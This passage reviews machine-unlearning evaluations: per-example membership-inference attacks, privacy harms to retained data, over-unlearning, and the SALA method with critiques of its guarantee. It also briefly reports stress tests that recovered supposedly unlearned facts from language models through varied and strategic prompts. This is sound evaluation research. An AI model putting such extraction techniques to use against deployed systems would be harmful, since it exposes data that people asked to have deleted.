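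RULI measures privacy by comparing outputs on unlearned examples with outputs on held-out ones. It separately measures how well the unlearning worked by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. U-LiRA's pseudo-code and experiment mixed up these two questions. Because RULI attacks selected examples, it also needs far fewer shadow models than U-LiRA.

Naderloui and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for focusing on average leakage. An average over randomly chosen examples can look safe even if the model badly exposes a few people's data. They therefore aimed RULI at examples likely to be vulnerable, and it succeeded more often than U-LiRA had.

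The choice of targets seems to explain at least part of that gain. When the team chose U-LiRA's targets in the same way, U-LiRA was more accurate than previously reported, even against strong unlearning methods. Testing vulnerable examples therefore seems worthwhile with any attack.

### Unlearning can expose other data

Averages also hide cases in which unlearning makes privacy worse. Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA's estimated probability of membership before and after unlearning for each of the 5,000 images in their chosen class. Most methods lowered the probability for most forgotten images, but every method raised it for some. Asking for deletion could therefore leave a person more exposed.

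The results were worse for the retain set. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify, and SCRUB and the sparsity method did the same to more than half. These figures cover a single class, and they count the images that became easier to identify without measuring how much the risk to each one grew.

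Extra training on the retain set is a likely cause, because it encourages overfitting. An overfitted model fits its training examples much better than new ones, which makes the training examples easier to recognise. Hayes and colleagues suggested using differential privacy for this extra training. Carlini, Papernot and others had earlier described a related "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed examples leaves others more exposed. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) also found that approximate unlearning harmed the privacy of retained examples in models trained without differential privacy.

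In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who can query the model before and after unlearning. The attacker records the probability that each version assigns to the correct label, then trains a small network to sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, while the attack's overall accuracy on ResNet-18 models ranged from 57% to 96%, depending on the dataset and unlearning method.

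Hayes and colleagues had already tried a three-way version of U-LiRA in their appendix when Fu and colleagues presented their own attack as the first three-way attack on unlearned models. The earlier version identified retained examples easily, and most of its errors confused forgotten examples with unseen ones. Fu and colleagues mention this test when they review earlier work, but later write that U-LiRA only models the forgotten and unseen cases. Their attack is new in using both versions of the model and in applying a single rule to all examples, which takes much less computation.

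This attack's success doesn't prove that unlearning failed, because the attack also worked when the operator retrained from scratch. In that case it scored 91% at recognising forgotten examples on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes of images. Removing an example changes the model's output on it, so an attacker with access to the old model can learn whose data the operator deleted, even if the unlearning was perfect. Comparing the two models can also expose people whose data stayed in the training set. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that using the old and new models together revealed more about retained data than using either one alone.

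Fu and colleagues also reported that full retraining made retained examples easier to identify. With an older population attack, the share of retained CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled as members rose from 80% to 91% in one table and to 93% in another. This is surprising if the forget set was small, because a retrained model is an ordinary model trained on slightly less data, so the remaining examples should be about as exposed as before. Part of the increase may come from the measure, which ignores how many unseen images the attack wrongly labels as members.

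Their evidence on overfitting is easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the three-way attack was right only 38% of the time when neither version of the model overfitted much, and 53% when both did. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the attack's accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 network from 63% to 44% and lowered the model's own accuracy by about five points. Differential privacy brought the attack close to chance but lowered the model's accuracy by at least 18 points.

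### Audits without shadow models

Training shadow models is the slowest part of all the per-example attacks. In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) took about 41 minutes to train one ResNet-18 shadow model, while their audit took a few seconds. The audit estimates what share of the forget set looks like unseen data in the model's internal features. On fully retrained models, where the right answer is 100%, its estimates were about 80% to 94%, compared with 73% to 90% for RULI.

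Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, split a group of examples in half and test whether the model's activations on the two halves are statistically dependent, as they tend to be when the model was trained on those examples. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data removed, the test's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.87 with groups of 400 examples and 0.99 with groups of 2,000. Sun and colleagues' audit needs about 200 examples to give stable results. Neither method can show whether a model has forgotten one person's record, which is what per-example attacks are meant to detect.

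## Why is it hard to unlearn every example equally well?

When Hayes and colleagues repeated their test on a language model, the result depended heavily on when they stopped unlearning. They fine-tuned PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023, on 300 examples they had made up and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 high-quality prompts and answers. A hundred of the made-up examples were random strings of letters and digits, another hundred revealed private facts, such as a person's salary, and the last hundred gave false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheese and cardboard. After 15 passes through the data, the model could complete all 300 from memory.

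The team then tried to unlearn each group with two simple methods. NegGrad raises the loss on the forget set, while GradDesc keeps training on the retain set. They ran U-LiRA after each of ten passes. Its accuracy on the private facts and false answers fell slowly and stayed at about 80% or higher. On the random strings, accuracy dropped sharply after two passes of GradDesc but then rose, and by the tenth pass the strings were as exposed as before unlearning.

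The paper reports that this experiment created 2,400 models, but its description implies 160. There were 20 models trained on everything, 120 unlearned versions of them (three groups of examples times two methods), and 20 models trained on LIMA alone. Multiplying the 120 unlearned models by the 20 LIMA-only models gives 2,400, but that counts pairs of models. Each of U-LiRA's bell curves was therefore based on only ten shadow models, compared with 128 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. However, the models in each group differed only in the order of their training data, which makes the attack easier than it would be in practice.

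### Unlearning too much

The random strings became exposed again because of over-unlearning. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on a string it was trained on, while models that never saw the string have a loss of about 5. Unlearning raises the loss, and when it reaches about 5, the string is well hidden. If the loss keeps rising to 8, the string stands out again, because a model that had never seen it would not do so badly. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) likewise treats under-unlearning and over-unlearning as separate risks.

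An operator could stop after two passes to protect the random strings, but the private facts would still be easy to detect. If a forget set contained both, no stopping point would work well for all of it.

### Randomness and speed

Unlearning every example equally well is hard partly because the data is processed in random order, so two runs of the same procedure end with different losses on the same example. Hayes and colleagues used SCRUB to unlearn one CIFAR-10 image in 100 models that differed only in this order. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability above 90% that the image had been in the training data, but it was wrong about ten of the models.

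Some randomness is expected, because retrained models vary too. After perfect unlearning, the attack would have been wrong about half the time, so SCRUB had hidden this image poorly and the attack failed on ten models by chance. But because results vary between models, a test on a single model can give a false impression of how well a method protects someone.

The other cause is that models unlearn some examples faster than others, while most methods are designed for a good average. SCRUB's stopping rule, for example, compares average accuracy on forgotten and unseen images. The two averages can match even if the model has unlearned half of the forgotten images too much and the other half too little.

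In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with a different test. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned image classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones. Gradient ascent on the forget set usually either changed the model very little or broke it. When the forget set was just ten random images, some runs came close to retraining, but an operator would have had to know the right learning rate and stopping time in advance. They suggested that each example may need a different stopping point.

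For some data there may be no good stopping point. If an operator picks a forget set at random, a retrained model should be about as accurate on it as on new data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derived a bound showing that with 200 forgotten examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by ten percentage points or more is under 4%. A method that pushes accuracy on the forget set far below accuracy on new data is therefore moving away from the retrained model. The researchers also showed, in a simplified mathematical model of a classifier, that when forgotten and retained examples are correlated, gradient ascent can do so from the first step, in which case leaving the model unchanged would be better than stopping at any later point.

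### An attempt to stop each example separately

Hayes and colleagues tried to deal with the differences in speed. For each random string, they first calculated the average log probability it received from models that had not been trained on it. During unlearning, they dropped a string from the training batches once its log probability fell below that average, and ended the run when they had dropped more than half of the strings.

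The method is given as NegGrad in the paper's text but as GradDesc in a figure caption. It was almost certainly NegGrad, because GradDesc trains only on the retain set and so has no forgotten examples to drop.

U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. The log probabilities of many strings kept falling after the team stopped unlearning them, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings. So the strings were not unlearned independently, and the procedure had no way to raise a string's log probability again once it had fallen too far.

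From these results, Hayes and colleagues hypothesised that it will be hard to build an approximate method with the same guarantees for all models and all data, because no common setting determines when it should stop. The experiment is fairly weak evidence for such a broad claim because it covered one kind of data and one method, and the researchers called the attempt naive.

### Giving each example its own target

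Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious version of the idea in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*. Their method, SALA, is added to existing unlearning algorithms. It moves the model's score for each forgotten example towards the scores from models that never trained on that example, and its score for each retained example towards the scores from models that did. For classifiers, the score is the same rescaled probability that U-LiRA uses.

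Let $s$ be the current model's score on an example, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores it should imitate. SALA calculates

$$z = \frac{s - (\mu + \epsilon\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random offset that it draws once per example in each run. Without the offset, SALA would push the score to exactly $\mu$ every time, whereas the scores of retrained models vary. Suppose that $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.6$. The target is then 2.3, and a score of 3.5 gives $z = 2.4$.

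SALA adds a weighted $z^2$ term to the loss, which penalizes scores that are too high or too low. It stops when at least 95% of examples have a $z$ between −2 and 2. This must hold separately for the retain set, the forget set, and the forgotten examples that should be hardest to unlearn.

To measure success, Xiao and colleagues compared each example's scores across many unlearned models with its scores across many retrained ones. Their per-example gap is the share of the two distributions that doesn't overlap, averaged over examples, so 0 means identical and 1 means completely separate. They also ran RULI, the newer per-example attack. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

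| Base method | Gap without SALA | Gap with SALA | RULI accuracy without SALA | RULI accuracy with SALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.90 | 0.12 | 92.4% | 52.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.34 | 0.11 | 68.7% | 52.1% |
| Sparsity | 0.32 | 0.11 | 70.0% | 52.1% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 86.67% comes from SalUn, which mainly changes the weights that matter most for the forget set. SalUn also started with by far the largest gap. The reduction was about two thirds for the other two methods. RULI also came close to chance on ImageNet (52.4%) and on the language model GPT-2 (50.9%).

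These results are impressive, but SALA trains the model to produce normal values of the same score the attack uses. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a little more training brings the forgotten examples back, as it did for many of the methods that Siddiqui and colleagues tested.

### Does SALA's guarantee hold?

Xiao and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gap of about 0.10 with their usual settings and perfectly known targets. The measured gaps were slightly higher, at 0.10 to 0.14.

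The theorem assumes that each example has at least a 95% chance of landing within the allowed range in any run. But the stopping rule only checks that 95% of examples are within the range in one run, so the same 5% could be outside it every time. When SALA unlearns 10,000 images, as in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, it could leave 500 of them exposed and still stop. The gap measure is an average, so it could also be small even if those 500 are exposed.

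The proof also seems to contain an error. The rule keeps a score within two standard deviations of its shifted target, $\mu + \epsilon\sigma$, but the proof treats this as within two standard deviations of $\mu$. Suppose an example's score ends up 1.9 standard deviations above its shifted target in every run. The example always passes the rule, but its scores are centred 1.9 standard deviations too high, so the gap is about 0.7 instead of 0.10. This could happen if scores start too high and the run stops as soon as they enter the range. The small measured gaps suggest this wasn't common in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

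SALA also needs the targets, which the full version gets from shadow models. Training these took 13 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 23 minutes for one ordinary model. In a test with eight successive deletion requests, this version took almost five times as long in total as retraining after every request. It would save time only if the operator already had the shadow models or expected many more requests.

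A version that needs less compute gets the targets from a single training run. It trains one model on all the data for the first fifth of the run, then makes two copies and trains each on a different half of the data. For any example, the copy whose half excludes it is used in place of a model that never saw it. Because that copy did see the example in the first fifth of the run, its scores are only rough estimates. This version handled the eight requests in under eight minutes, with a larger gap (0.21 to 0.25) and a RULI accuracy of about 56% in the main tests. An operator has to choose this version before training the model.

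SALA answers part of the 2024 hypothesis. The same stopping rule worked for image classifiers and a language model, and with three base methods, because it measures each example against its own normal range. But the hypothesis was about guarantees, and SALA doesn't yet have one that covers every example. Its best results also depend on training many models, which approximate unlearning is supposed to avoid.

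### When passing a test doesn't mean forgetting

Even a strong attack like U-LiRA can miss a difference between unlearned and never-seen examples when its bell curves fit the scores badly. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned scores formed two separate clusters but had almost the same overall mean and variance as the never-seen scores. Suppose half of the unlearned scores are near −1 and half near 1, while the never-seen scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A bell curve fitted to the unlearned scores looks the same as the never-seen curve, so the attack finds almost no difference.

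In their constructed case, U-LiRA was right 58% of the time. When they replaced the bell curves with a kernel density estimate, which takes its shape from the data, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. On a real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. They noted that a dishonest operator could pass the test by giving a model's scores two clusters, which is easy to do without retraining the model.

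SALA also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Xiao and colleagues checked this assumption on ordinary trained models and found that the scores fitted about as well as random draws from a bell curve. But they didn't check the scores of unlearned models, where the problem arose in 2024. Those scores could form two clusters, each one standard deviation from the mean, and satisfy SALA's stopping rule while looking nothing like the scores of retrained models. The assumption therefore matters for the guarantee, even if the measured results are sound.

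A test can also miss knowledge because its questions are phrased in only one way. Microsoft and UMass researchers recovered forgotten facts from language models that had done well on a standard forgetting benchmark by varying the questions and using strategic prompts, according to Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026). The underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), used one small model and facts about fictional authors, and an imperfect automated judge scored the answers.

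Such stress tests can also err in the other direction. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that these tests often give the model new information, which makes it hard to tell what the model knew beforehand. A multiple-choice question, for example, contains the right answer.

### Stating who the attacker is

Hayes and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes an unlearning method state its threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and can do, and what protection the method is meant to give. These details would determine which attacks the method has to withstand. A method that only has to protect against strangers who query a chatbot needs different tests from one that has to protect against someone with the model's weights and enough computing power to train shadow models.

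They also suggested looking for formal bounds on how well any attack could do, as Papernot and others had already done for ordinary membership inference. For instance, if a proof showed that the gap between an example's unlearned and retrained scores was at most 0.10, no attacker who saw only one such score could be right more than 55% of the time.
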